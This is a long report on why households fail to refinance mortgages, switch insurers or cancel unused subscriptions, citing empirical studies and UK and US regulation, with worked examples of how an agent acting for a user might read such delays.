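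The formula assumes that rates are as likely to rise as to fall and that borrowers don't mind risk. Someone who prefers a certain saving now should probably refinance sooner. Few people probably do this calculation, so many who wait the right amount of time are presumably lucky. Those who refinance often get it wrong too. *Why Do Borrowers Make Mortgage Refinancing Mistakes?* (Agarwal, Rosen and Yao, 2016) estimated that 50% of Americans who refinanced did so at the wrong rate, 17% waited too long, and 10% did both.

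### Danish borrowers who were free to refinance

A borrower who is well past the threshold may still have a good reason for not refinancing, such as a lender's refusal. *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (Andersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) largely avoids this problem by studying Denmark, where borrowers can refinance even if their credit has worsened or their home is worth less than the loan, provided they don't take out extra money. They can also add the fees to the loan, so they don't need savings to refinance.

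The researchers followed 614,811 households with fixed-rate loans between 2009 and 2017, while mortgage rates fell from almost 5% to below 2%. They used the formula to calculate each household's threshold for each quarter. About half of the loans that were still past the threshold four years after passing it had not been refinanced.

Of the households that refinanced, 35% had earlier passed up a better opportunity. A hidden burden, such as the trouble of arranging a new loan, might have raised the gain households needed to make refinancing worthwhile. But if that burden were constant, a household would never turn down a large gain and later accept a smaller one.

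Andersen and colleagues therefore used a two-part model, much like the model of attention and switching cost at the start of this report. In some quarters a household is "asleep" and won't refinance however large the gain. In others it is "awake" and refinances, with some random error, if the gain exceeds the fees plus the hidden cost. Following the same households over time helps distinguish inattention from a high hidden cost. A household that is always awake but has a high hidden cost ignores small gains and reliably takes large ones, while one that is usually asleep seldom refinances, whatever the gain.

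On average, the fees alone justified waiting to refinance until interest rates had fallen by 0.83 percentage points. Hidden costs, worth about $1,600 on average, raised this threshold to 1.46 points. Borrowers had, on average, an 87% chance of not considering refinancing at all in a given quarter.

These estimates suggest that a delay is stronger evidence of neglect when refinancing would cut a household's rate by more. Of 100 households, about 87 are asleep. If refinancing would cut their rate by 1 point, most of the 13 who are awake will also stay put, so an agent can infer almost nothing from a delay about whether a household has looked. If it would cut their rate by 2.5 points, and nine in ten of those awake refinance, then about 87 of the 88 who stay are asleep.

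However, the model would also tend to classify a borrower as "asleep" if they read every letter from the bank but rejected each offer out of distrust, because the size of the gain would not affect their decision.

Older households, and those with less education, income or wealth, were more likely to be inattentive to their mortgages. Middle-aged and wealthier households had higher hidden costs, perhaps because their time was worth more. Households missed savings averaging 0.58% of income, but the poorest fifth missed 1.18%.

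Andersen and colleagues also simulated a fall in rates large enough for 90% of borrowers to gain from refinancing. In the simulation, getting half of the inattentive borrowers to pay attention increased refinancing much more than changing the fees to favour small loans. An experiment with 12,000 Irish households also suggests that prompts can help. Byrne, Devine and colleagues (2023), in *The Last Mile of Monetary Policy*, found that redesigning a bank's notices made little difference, but a follow-up reminder had a much larger effect.

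### Americans who missed clear gains

In the United States, most people who appear to be overpaying either have reason to wait or might not qualify for a new loan. *Failure to Refinance* (Keys, Pope and Pope, 2014) examined about a million mortgages that were active in December 2010, when new loans cost about 4.3%. A simple comparison of interest and fees suggested that 91% of borrowers would save by refinancing, but only 41% should have refinanced under a simplified version of Agarwal and colleagues' rule. The paper then narrowed the sample to borrowers who had good credit when they took out the loan, had never paid late and owed less than 90% of their home's value. About 20% of this group should have refinanced and had not.

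The median household in that 20% was giving up about $160 a month. Over the life of the loan this was worth roughly $11,500, after allowing for fees, taxes, discounting and the chance of moving. Two years later, when rates had fallen to record lows, 40% of these households still had the same mortgage.

Some of these borrowers may have lost income and no longer qualified to refinance, which couldn't be seen in the data. But the share who should have refinanced was almost the same in counties with low unemployment (19%) as in those with high unemployment (20.2%), so lost income probably doesn't explain most of the failure to refinance.

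Keys and colleagues also studied borrowers who definitely qualified. In July 2011, a Chicago housing nonprofit wrote to 446 of its borrowers, offering to refinance their loans at 4.7%. It had already approved them, and they could add the fees to the loan. These borrowers had attended the nonprofit's counselling sessions and had reason to trust it, but 84% did not respond. The median household that didn't respond would have saved $17,700 in interest over the life of the loan, before discounting.

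A year later the nonprofit offered a 3.99% rate to 140 households, nearly all of which had ignored the first letter, and 24% accepted. Those that accepted got a better rate than they would have had in 2011, but this doesn't show that they had been waiting for one. In a third round in 2013, 13% of 193 households accepted.

The researchers then reached 32 of the non-responders by phone. Up to a quarter had not opened the letter. Of those who had, just over a third had meant to call but were too busy or never got round to it, and another third thought the savings too small. Twelve of the 32 said they would be happy for a loan officer to ring them. People who answer a phone survey are probably easier to engage than those who don't, but at least these 12 had not meant their silence as a refusal.

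### Suspicion of the bank

Some borrowers do not believe the offers they read. In *What's the Catch?*, Johnson, Meier and Toubia (2019) studied offers that a large American lender made under a federal programme for people with little or no home equity. The lender had pre-approved the borrowers and charged nothing upfront. With κ at zero, the formula's threshold is also zero, so waiting had no option value unless accepting would have made it harder to refinance again.

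According to Columbia Business School's research summary *The Reluctance of Homeowners to Refinance* (2019), 51% of 550,000 borrowers did not refinance. Those who did not apply gave up an average of $8,719.

An earlier draft, *Money Left on the Kitchen Table* (2015), describes a survey that asked borrowers, for example, whether they agreed that a lower rate from their lender must come with "a catch." Borrowers who were one standard deviation more suspicious than average were about 6 percentage points less likely to apply for the first offer. The lender would have had to cut the interest rate by a further 2 points to offset this. Financial literacy and skill with numbers did not explain the low take-up.

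This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 2.3% of the people invited to the survey responded. One of the four questions used to measure suspicion was about paperwork, so the measure partly reflects how much hassle people expected. Some borrowers may have become less suspicious because they had refinanced and found no catch. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show suspicion caused people to refuse.

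They also tested three ways of making the offer more attractive to borrowers who had not yet refinanced: a flyer from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies; a promise of $500 if the process took more than 30 days; and gift cards worth up to $100. None increased applications, and the gift cards may have slightly reduced them. Borrowers may have been suspicious, since a gift can make an offer look even more like a trick, or they may never have opened the letter.

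Yoon's *Barriers to Reentry* (2025) provides better evidence that distrust itself keeps people from acting. Busy loan officers take longer to complete mortgages, so some borrowers face long delays largely by chance. A delay of 60 days or more reduced later refinancing by 16–24% per quarter, mainly because borrowers lost trust in the original lender.

Distrust can be a form of friction or a sound reason to refuse an offer. A borrower who wrongly expects hidden fees needs accurate information, preferably from someone who doesn't profit from the loan. A borrower whose lender took months over the last mortgage has reason to avoid that lender, and an agent should look for another. In the federal programme, borrowers were wrong to fear hidden costs but had some reason to doubt the bank's motives. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that lenders facing little competition cut rates by less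 than they could have.

In either case, the agent should not treat distrust as a reason to refinance without asking. That would leave the false belief uncorrected in the first case and override a reasonable judgement in the second.

### British borrowers whose deals have ended

British borrowers face this decision more often, because most mortgages there have a low introductory rate for a few years and then a *reversion rate*, which is often higher. Most borrowers take out a new deal at that point, according to *When discounted rates end*, a study published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. The FCA tracks the minority who do not.

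Its follow-up, *Switching in the mortgage market* (2022), used data from the second half of 2021, when roughly 1.1 million mortgages were on reversion rates. MoneyAge's *370,000 borrowers could save money by switching mortgage* reports that about another 190,000 could have switched but would not have saved. Some people could not switch at all. MoneyAge's *FCA estimates there are still 47,000 mortgage prisoners in UK* describes 47,000 such borrowers who would have benefited from switching and another 30,000 who probably would not have. An agent that treated everyone on a reversion rate as neglectful would have been wrong about many of them.

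An FCA study in 2019 found that up to 800,000 people were missing out on savings. The number who would gain depends partly on the rates available, so the lower figure in 2022 doesn't necessarily mean that borrowers had become more attentive.

Borrowers who had not switched were less likely to have used a broker for their original deal, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes new research on mortgage switching*, so they may have had nobody to remind them when that deal ended. UK Finance's *When affordability is a key concern for many home buyers* describes more recent research for Principality Building Society, which found that customers usually think about their mortgage only when they feel they have to or see a clear benefit. The researchers interviewed customers in 2025 but did not measure how common each reason for staying was.

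In the first half of 2026, almost 900,000 British borrowers locked in a new mortgage deal up to six months before their old one ended, according to Financial Reporter's *Almost 900,000 borrowers lock in new deal six months ahead of maturity*. But staying on the reversion rate after a deal ends can also be sensible. Fixed deals usually charge for early repayment, so someone about to sell may be better off paying the higher reversion rate for a few months.

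### What an agent needs to know about a delay

Suppose two American borrowers have each spent a year paying 1.5 percentage points more than the market rate. Both deduct interest at the 28% tax rate and face the usual fees. One owes $250,000 and expects to stay for about ten years, so the threshold for refinancing is 1.39 points and the delay is costing money. The other owes $100,000 and expects to move in about five years, which raises the threshold to 2.27 points and makes waiting the right decision.

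An agent could find the balance, interest rate and fees in the loan documents, but it would have to ask the borrower about plans to move. It would also need to know whether a lender would approve the borrower, and how long the gap between the borrower's rate and the market rate had been above the threshold for refinancing. If rates fell last week, a borrower who hasn't refinanced yet isn't neglecting the mortgage.

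Even a long delay past the threshold could be deliberate, so the agent should look for signs that the borrower has considered refinancing. Someone who compared lenders in the spring and is holding out for 4.5% has a plan that the agent can check against the formula. A borrower who says they are waiting for a better rate but has no figure in mind may just be putting off refinancing. If the borrower has turned down an offer, the agent needs to know whether the problem was the rate or the lender.

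Asking these questions takes little time, and a mistake can be expensive. The first borrower loses about $225 after tax for each month of delay, while refinancing for someone about to sell could waste $4,500 in fees.

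## Insurance: loyalty penalties and what happens to prices when everyone switches

To charge its existing customers more, a company only needs to know which of them will stay, not why. In September 2018, Citizens Advice made a *super-complaint* to the CMA, a procedure that lets certain consumer bodies demand a reasoned reply from the regulator within 90 days. It complained that suppliers were exploiting customers who stayed in five markets: mobile phones, broadband, cash savings, home insurance and mortgages. Citizens Advice estimated that one person could pay a loyalty penalty of almost £900 a year across the five markets.

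The CMA's reply, *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018), put the total penalty at about £4 billion a year. It found that the penalty arose in three ways. In broadband and mortgages, the price often jumped when an introductory deal ended. Home insurers tended to raise the price at each renewal, a practice known as *price walking*. Some broadband customers stayed on old packages when they could have had faster ones for the same price.

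The CMA also criticised suppliers that made a contract harder to leave than to enter, renewed it without enough warning, or gave customers no choice about automatic renewal. It opened investigations into anti-virus software and urged regulators to consider limiting the price gap between old and new customers.

### Where the £4 billion comes from

The total combines five estimates, each of which the CMA took from a different kind of comparison.

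| Market | Total per year | People or households affected | Average penalty per year | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash savings | £1,136 million | Not known | £48 for a typical cash ISA | Interest on accounts over five years old and under two |
| Broadband | £990 million | 8.7 million | £112 | Average spending after and during the initial contract |
| Mortgages | £800 million | 0.8 million | £1,000 | The borrower's rate and a new two-year deal from the same lender |
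| Home insurance | £709 million | 12.4 million | £57 | Renewal prices and prices for new customers |
| Mobile phones sold with a contract | £330 million | 1.5 million | £222 | Handset charges that continue after the initial contract |

The mortgage figure is the most reliable. The FCA left out borrowers with little left to repay, matched each of the others to a deal they could have had, and found that only about half would have gained. The broadband figure is much rougher, since customers whose contracts have run out may spend more because they have bigger packages. The savings data dated from 2013. For mobile phones, Citizens Advice had estimated that 4 million people were still paying for handsets after their initial contract, but suppliers' records suggested that only 3.7 million handset customers were out of contract at all.

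Older and poorer people seemed more likely to pay the penalty. The CMA cites a survey in which 43% of people aged 65 and over had kept the same home insurer for at least ten years, compared with 16% of all adults with home insurance. In another survey, 44% of people on low incomes said they shopped around for insurance little or not at all, compared with 15% of those on high incomes. But unemployed renters and people with poor credit scores tended to shop around for home insurance. Long-standing customers may also have negotiated a good price, and the CMA could not establish whether vulnerable people paid more.

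### What a penalty shows about the customer

A loyalty penalty is good evidence that the seller expects people to stay. If most customers would leave over a £60 increase, the seller would lose money by charging it. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) report in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that the FCA found most home and motor insurers had used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and had set their prices accordingly.

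The loyalty penalty is much weaker evidence of why people stay, because an insurer earns the same from someone who values its claims service as from someone who has never opened a renewal letter. In the research the CMA reviewed, mobile customers mostly said they trusted their provider or thought it was already the best or cheapest. Savers thought they had little to gain from moving. Home insurance customers underestimated the savings and overestimated how long switching would take.

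Some people also pay the penalty without knowing it exists. In polling by Citizens Advice, 60% of people thought home insurers charged loyal customers more than new ones, and the rest disagreed or didn't know. Even those who expect a penalty may not know how much they are paying.

As with the Danish mortgages, the more a customer overpays, the less likely they are to have compared prices and stayed because of a mild preference.

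### Price walking over five years

Suppose home insurers charge new customers £180 and add £30 at each renewal, although the risk has not changed. Half the customers switch every year. The other half switch every five years and are spread evenly across those years. The last column shows what happens if insurers must charge everyone the same price and still collect the same total.

| Year | Stays for five years | Switches every year | Single price for everyone |
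|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180 | £180 | £210 |
| 2 | £210 | £180 | £210 |
| 3 | £240 | £180 | £210 |
| 4 | £270 | £180 | £210 |
| 5 | £300 | £180 | £210 |
| Total | £1,200 | £900 | £1,050 |

In a hypothetical example, a customer who stays pays 67% more than a new one by the fifth year. Citizens Advice's *The insurance loyalty penalty* cites a similar actual gap, an FCA finding that people who had renewed for more than five years paid 70% more on average than new customers.

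The example also shows why people would not save £4 billion if the price gap closed. Those who stay pay £240 a year on average, so the usual method puts their loyalty penalty at £60 each. With a single price, they save only £30, all of it funded by higher prices for the people who used to switch. The CMA describes a *waterbed effect*, in which suppliers use their profits from long-standing customers to fund cheap deals for new ones. If the effect is complete, lowering one price raises the other by enough to leave the average unchanged.

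### The ban on price walking

After a market study, the FCA banned price walking in home and motor insurance from 1 January 2022. Linklaters' *Measures to protect loyal home and motor insurance customers* reports that 6 million loyal policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. This estimate is a better guide to what loyal customers might gain from equal treatment than one based on the cheaper new-customer price.

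Under the ban, an insurer cannot charge a renewing customer more than it would charge them as a new customer. It must also let people cancel automatic renewal at least as easily as they can buy a policy. The FCA expected lower prices to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years.

Chan and colleagues evaluated the ban for the FCA, using policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers between 2019 and early 2024. The table shows the average prices they found.

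| Customers | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance, new | £177 | £222 |
| Home insurance, renewing | £272 | £272 |
| Motor insurance, new | £458 | £569 |
| Motor insurance, renewing | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the price gap between renewing and new customers almost halved, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, new customers already paid slightly more, and the gap widened from £21 to £109. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too, because renewing drivers are much less risky on average and had been paying almost as much as new ones.

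These averages are not adjusted for inflation, which pushed up repair costs sharply after 2021. The ban applied to every insurer, so the researchers had no unaffected group to use as a comparison. To estimate the ban's effect, they instead compared groups of policies whose prices had risen steeply the longer customers stayed before the ban to groups whose prices had hardly risen. If the ban lowered prices, it should have lowered them more in the first kind of group.

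By this method, the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, a little over 1%, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. This would save motorists about £1.6 billion over ten years, less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had expected. In home insurance, the researchers found no clear effect on the average price. They suggest that competition may be weaker there, since the ten largest firms have about 80% of the market, or that the method missed a small effect. The ban may therefore have mainly moved costs from long-standing customers to new ones, much as in the worked example.

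Switching changed less than prices did. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left their insurer fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Some who left may have given up insurance altogether. Newer customers became more likely to leave and long-standing ones less likely. Long-standing customers had also become less likely to find a better price elsewhere, so their lower departure rate doesn't mean they had become less attentive.

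Insurers may also have found ways round the ban. A company can launch a cheap brand, gather customers, raise the price for everyone on that brand, and then repeat this with another. It can also offer newcomers a cheaper "bronze" policy while existing customers renew what is now called "gold". Existing customers could then pay more than they need to, even if a new customer would pay the same price for the same policy. Chan and colleagues say that regulators must judge case by case whether such a strategy is legitimate.

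One academic critic, Fu, fears that bans like this could make insurers compete less and lead to "collusive high prices", according to Insurance Business' *Banning loyalty penalties in insurance could backfire, expert warns*. The FCA's evaluation does not support this for motor insurance, and its results for home insurance are too uncertain to settle the question.

### When better choices make insurance worse

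American employers offer health plans whose premiums depend on who joins them, so one employee's choice can affect what others pay. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, Handel (2014) describes a study of 8,000 employees at one company where the premium for comprehensive cover went up. Employees hired that year chose a plan at the new prices, while those hired a year earlier had chosen at the old prices, and many of them would stay in the comprehensive plan if they did nothing.

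The groups had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical demographically, so they should have wanted similar cover. Yet the newest employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan. Both groups faced the same prices, but only one already had a plan, so the difference reveals inertia. Handel's article for LSE puts the average loss from inertia at $2,032 a year, based on a model that also allowed for people's health and their dislike of risk.

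As with the Medicare estimates, the employees may have stayed partly because they liked their old plan, in which case they lost less than $2,032.

In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2011) simulated a policy that reduced inertia. Employees were better off when premiums stayed fixed, but worse off overall when premiums changed to reflect who was in each plan. In that case, the policy doubled the harm from *adverse selection*, which occurs when people who expect high medical bills choose generous cover and drive up its price.

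Suppose 50 employees each have $10,000 of medical costs a year and another 50 each have $2,000. All of the first group and 30 of the second are in the comprehensive plan, and its premium equals its members' average cost, $7,000. The 30 healthy members would do better in a basic plan but have never looked at one. If one of them leaves, the premium for the other 79 members rises by $63, but if all 30 leave, it rises by $3,000 to $10,000 for the 50 who remain.

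Much of this moves costs from healthy employees to ill ones. The overall loss comes from people who give up cover that was worth providing. For example, someone who expects $4,000 of medical costs and would pay up to $8,000 for the security of the comprehensive plan would buy it at $7,000 but not at $10,000.

This problem should be smaller in British motor insurance, because insurers charge each driver according to risk. When a careful driver leaves, the insurer loses a low premium along with the low expected claims, so it has less reason to charge everyone else more.

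### When attentive customers bring prices down

If sellers have been profiting from inattention, mass switching can help even the people who don't choose well. *The Impact of Consumer Inattention on Insurer Pricing* (Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton, 2017) estimates that premiums for Medicare drug plans would fall if everyone were attentive. The average member would save $1,050 over three years, and the government could save $1.3 billion, or 1% of what it spent on subsidising these members.

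Their early draft (2015) estimated that members would save $162 over three years if they became attentive while premiums stayed the same, but $536 once insurers responded by cutting premiums. About 70% of the gain in the draft therefore came from lower premiums, though the final version replaced these totals. An insurer that can't rely on customers to stay has less reason to attract them with a low price and raise it later. In the draft's data, premiums were 63% higher in 2009 than in 2006, although drug costs had risen only modestly.

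The rules of the two markets help explain why Ho and colleagues reached such a different result from Handel. Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members, a system called *risk adjustment*. It also covers about three-quarters of the programme's cost, so healthy people have good reason to stay in it. In Handel's simulation, by contrast, a plan that lost its healthy members had to charge the rest more.

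*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* models how inertia affects both adverse selection and market power in California's public health insurance exchange. Four insurers dominated the exchange, which used risk adjustment. In the model, ending inertia made adverse selection worse but weakened the insurers' market power so much that average premiums fell by 13.2% and welfare rose by $902 per person a year. The benefits were much smaller in simulated markets that lacked market power or risk adjustment.

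None of these researchers observed a market where everyone had become attentive. They estimated how people chose and calculated how insurers would respond, so the results depend on how well the models describe insurers' behaviour. Still, the California study gives good reason to expect results to differ between markets.

### One household or all of them

In the home insurance example, if an agent starts switching one long-standing customer's insurer every year, that household saves an average of £60 a year. Insurers could recover this by charging each of 100 customers 60p more. If agents did the same for all 50 long-standing customers, insurers would lose £3,000 and have to raise the new-customer price from £180 to £210. The 50 would then save £30 each instead of £60, and the people who had always switched would pay £30 more.

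Switching also costs insurers money. In this example, 60 of the 100 customers were already new to their insurer each year, so mass switching adds 40 more. If commission and paperwork cost £25 per new customer, the extra switches raise everyone's price by £10, to £220. The original switchers now lose £40 each, twice what each of the others gains.

The result changes if £40 of the average price was profit that insurers could earn only because half their customers never looked elsewhere. If insurers now compete for those customers and lose that profit as a result, the price falls from £220 to £180. The long-standing customers then keep their full £60 saving, and the original switchers pay no more than before.

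A user who gains by switching therefore keeps that gain when everyone else switches too, if it comes out of the seller's profit or if the new product costs less to provide, for example because the household has dropped cover it didn't need. The gain shrinks if higher prices for loyal customers funded the discount, and switching can leave people worse off overall if it breaks up a shared insurance pool.

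An agent can't tell from a price comparison where a discount comes from. The CMA suggests looking at how fiercely companies compete for new customers, and whether most people switch occasionally or the same people switch repeatedly. Companies have good reason to offer a low first-year price to someone who will probably stay for a few years, but little reason if that person will leave again next year. If agents switched everyone every year, many introductory deals might disappear.

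*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, raises a similar possibility. If enough people delegated their finances to AI agents, money could move continuously as each agent looked for the best result for its own user. Mills says this could, in theory, change prices, products or services in markets such as savings and insurance.

Savings accounts show how this might happen. Mills reports that £300 billion is sitting in low-interest accounts, and banks have tended to pay less on old accounts than on new ones. An agent could easily earn one saver more interest by moving their money. If agents moved most of the £300 billion, banks would have less cheap money to fund attractive rates for new customers. When the FCA considered a minimum rate for older accounts, it similarly estimated that newer customers would receive lower rates.

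Mills also warns that AI systems built on similar models and data could behave alike. If many agents chose the same savings account at once, the bank might withdraw the offer before most of their users' money arrived.

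## Subscriptions: whether paying without using means wanting to cancel

An agent often has a record of whether a user is using a subscription, which it lacks for insurance or savings. It might see that a user pays £14 a month for a streaming service they haven't opened for three months. The user may have forgotten about it, or may keep meaning to cancel and putting it off. They may also be keeping it for later, perhaps for when the football season starts, or paying for a daughter who watches at university. People also pay for some services mainly to keep the provider going. *Netflix and bill* (Harford, 2023) includes support for writers and artists among the things people now subscribe to.

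Only forgetting and putting off cancelling are friction. Forgetting seems common. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper about free trials, cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents blamed forgetfulness for paying for subscriptions they no longer used. But someone who keeps an idle subscription on purpose may not describe it as one they "no longer use", so surveys like this could easily miss them.

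### What happens when a card is replaced

A payment card's expiry date is unrelated to what its holder thinks of their subscriptions. When the bank replaces the card, the provider usually stops getting paid and has to ask for the new details. A customer who could previously keep the subscription by doing nothing will now lose it by doing nothing. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses this reversal to study ten popular American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers.

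The data came from a large card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. The final sample contained 635,021 subscriptions, each paid for with a card that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In ordinary months, about 2 in every 100 original subscribers left. Around the time of card replacement, about 8 in every 100 left in each of two months. The drop came at 6, 12 or 18 months depending on when the card was replaced, so it can't be explained only by people tiring of a service after a certain time.

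Grocery spending on the replaced cards soon recovered completely, which suggests that most customers kept using the account rather than moving all their spending to a different card. But the researchers couldn't link one person's accounts, so they would have counted anyone who moved only the subscription to another one as having cancelled.

Einav and colleagues used two models to estimate how much money inertia brings in. In both, how much a subscriber values the service drifts over time. In the first, subscribers cancel once the service is worth less to them than its price, but only in months when they think about it. They estimate that subscribers do think about it in 18% of months on average, ranging from under 5% for one service to 50% for another. At 18% a month, 55% of subscribers would go three months without thinking about cancelling, so an unwanted subscription could easily last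 through the three idle months the agent has seen.

Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% over what it would have been if all subscribers had been attentive. At a service with that average increase, about 47% of revenue would come from inattention. The effect varied widely between services. Subscribers to one service stayed for an average of 14.2 months, but would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had been attentive. For another, the figures were 23.8 and 20.4 months.

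In the second model, everyone pays attention, but cancelling and entering new card details are both a nuisance. The estimated increase in revenue under this model is 120%. Both models fit the data well, and the researchers could not tell which was more accurate. They think inattention probably matters more, but describe the evidence as circumstantial. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that the remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten, but not someone who has already tried to cancel by phone and given up waiting.

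### Why this is a better test than low use

The card test allows for every reason a person might have for keeping a subscription. A household may not "use" its burglar alarm for years, and a reader may pay for a small magazine without opening it. Both have a reason to enter the new card number, even though their usage records look like neglect. A customer who enters it has acted to keep the subscription, which is much better evidence of preference than another month of automatic payments.

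A lapse is weaker evidence that the customer wanted to leave. Someone who never reads the provider's email loses the subscription by doing nothing, which is also how they had been keeping it. In the switching-cost model, people who value the service only slightly above its price also let it lapse, because entering the card details is too much trouble. Einav and colleagues found that about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, whether or not the card had changed, returned within the 25 months studied.

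The first model assumes that everyone pays attention when their card changes, so it may overstate inertia by treating missed emails as decisions to leave. It may also understate inertia, because some providers may update card details automatically, so their customers never had to choose. When Einav and colleagues allowed for automatic updates, the estimated effect on revenue grew.

### Readers who expected to forget

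Card replacement shows how existing subscribers behave, but not how many people didn't sign up because they expected to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, readers who reached the paywall saw one of several randomly assigned trial offers. The trial lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. At the end, it either renewed automatically or stopped unless the reader renewed it. A continuing subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. To cancel, a subscriber had to contact the publisher by phone, letter, email or a web page.

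If readers had expected to cancel on time without much trouble, automatic renewal should hardly have affected sign-ups. The table shows its effect on sign-ups for all subscriptions, including the trial offers.

| Outcome | Effect of offering automatic renewal |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Time subscribed in the first months after the trial | 20–38% more |
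| Readers who subscribed at any point in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any point, including the trial | 23% fewer |

Charging €0.99 for the trial instead of nothing reduced sign-ups by only 9%. Miller and colleagues estimate that automatic renewal put off about as many readers as adding €4 to the trial price would have.

Looking only at trial customers would have led to the opposite conclusion about automatic renewal, because those who accepted it were many times more likely to become paying subscribers than those whose trial ended. But fewer people accepted a trial with automatic renewal, and many of those offered a trial without it subscribed later in a different way. Automatic renewal brought in slightly more money, about 2.5 cents per reader, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

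From these patterns, the researchers estimate that 46% of people were prone to inertia, with an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they didn't want. About 92% of this group knew they were prone to inertia, though the estimate drops to as low as 83% depending on which subscribers the researchers counted. Those who knew accepted automatic renewal only if the trial was worth the risk of paying for longer than they wished.

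It is less certain how fully people foresee their inertia. The main model assumes that each inert person is either fully aware of their inertia or not aware of it at all. An alternative model, based on cancellation costs, allowed for partial awareness. In that model, about 77% of people underestimated those costs, with a plausible range from 13% to 80%. Some readers may also have stayed away because the automatic-renewal offer made them think less of the newspaper. Long after the trial, frequent readers who had been offered it were still avoiding subscriptions, even though the terms were by then the same for everyone.

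Miller and colleagues estimate that people unaware of their inertia were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as in the population, so an agent that reviews old subscriptions isn't looking at a typical sample of people. The agent could also use people's foresight by asking, when a user starts a trial, whether it should cancel the trial before the first full payment.

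### Reminders and easy cancellation in law

Einav and colleagues also simulated a rule that would end a subscription every six months unless the customer renewed it. The rule removed 45% of the additional revenue from inertia in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model.

Britain is about to introduce milder requirements. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act became law in May 2024, but its subscription rules have not yet taken effect. According to *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, companies will have to send a reminder before a renewal payment at least once every six months, or before each payment if payments are less frequent. Customers who signed up online must be able to cancel online. They will also get 14 days to cancel after a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price contract,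 or after a contract renews for a year or more. If a company fails to send a reminder, customers can claim a refund without proving a loss.

An unread reminder still leaves the subscription running, so the effect on neglected subscriptions will probably be smaller than in the simulation.

In August 2026 the government moved the start of the rules from spring 2027 to January, in an announcement titled *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living*. The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* set the date as 1 January. On 5 December they still needed Parliament's approval, according to Subscription Compass' commercial guide, *UK subscription rules January 2027*. The rules will not cover contracts made before they start, so a forgotten subscription that an agent finds this winter will have none of the new protections. The rules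 also exclude utilities, insurance, financial services and telecoms.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a "click to cancel" rule in October 2024 that would have required companies to make leaving as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it doesn't require regular reminders. The FTC continued to enforce that law, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about how it enrolled people in Prime and made it hard for them to leave.

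### The evidence for one cancellation

Most subscriptions are wanted, which limits what an agent can infer from low use. *The UK's subscription economy crackdown and what this means for tech businesses* (Gates, 2026) reports a government estimate that 9.7 million of Britain's 155 million subscriptions, about 6%, are unwanted.

The newspaper experiment gives a rough idea of how often people leave wanted and unwanted subscriptions idle. Among readers whose two-week trial had renewed automatically, 51% did not visit the site in the next two weeks, compared with only 9% of those who had actively renewed. If these rates apply to unwanted and wanted subscriptions in general, 32 unwanted subscriptions and 87 wanted ones would be idle for two weeks, so the chance that an idle subscription is unwanted would be only 27%.

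Three idle months should be stronger evidence that a subscription is unwanted. Suppose that 45% of unwanted subscriptions and 3% of wanted ones go unused for that long, which gives 28 of each. The agent then looks for a reason to keep each one, such as a second person logging in, stored files or a seasonal purpose. If it finds a reason for 20 of the wanted subscriptions and 4 of the unwanted ones, 24 of the remaining 32 are unwanted.

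| What the agent knows | Unwanted | Wanted | Chance that the subscription is unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about use | 63 | 937 | 6% |
| Unused for two weeks | 32 | 87 | 27% |
| Unused for three months | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| Unused for three months, with no visible reason to keep it | 24 | 8 | 75% |

The two-week rates come from only 160 readers of one newspaper, and some readers whose trial renewed automatically will have wanted the subscription. The three-month rates and the results of the agent's search are invented. Still, the example shows why the agent should look for a reason to keep the subscription before it proposes cancelling. It should also check whether the user has recently entered new card details. If 90% of people would enter them for a subscription they wanted and 30% for one they didn't, finding that the user had done so would lower the 75% to about 50%.

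Even at a 75% probability that the user wants to cancel, cancelling without asking would be wrong for one user in four. How sure an agent must be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. The cost of leaving an unwanted £14 monthly subscription alone is limited. A user with an 85% chance of failing to cancel each month would take nearly seven months on average to cancel, and would pay about £93 in that time.

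A wrong cancellation can do more harm. If the user had an old rate of £14 a month and can rejoin only at £20, they pay £72 a year more for as long as they stay. A storage company may delete a family's photographs after the account closes, and rejoining won't bring them back. If the subscription paid for a monitored alarm, the household may not discover the service has stopped until after a break-in.

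## Search engines and coin tosses: whether people pushed to change regret it

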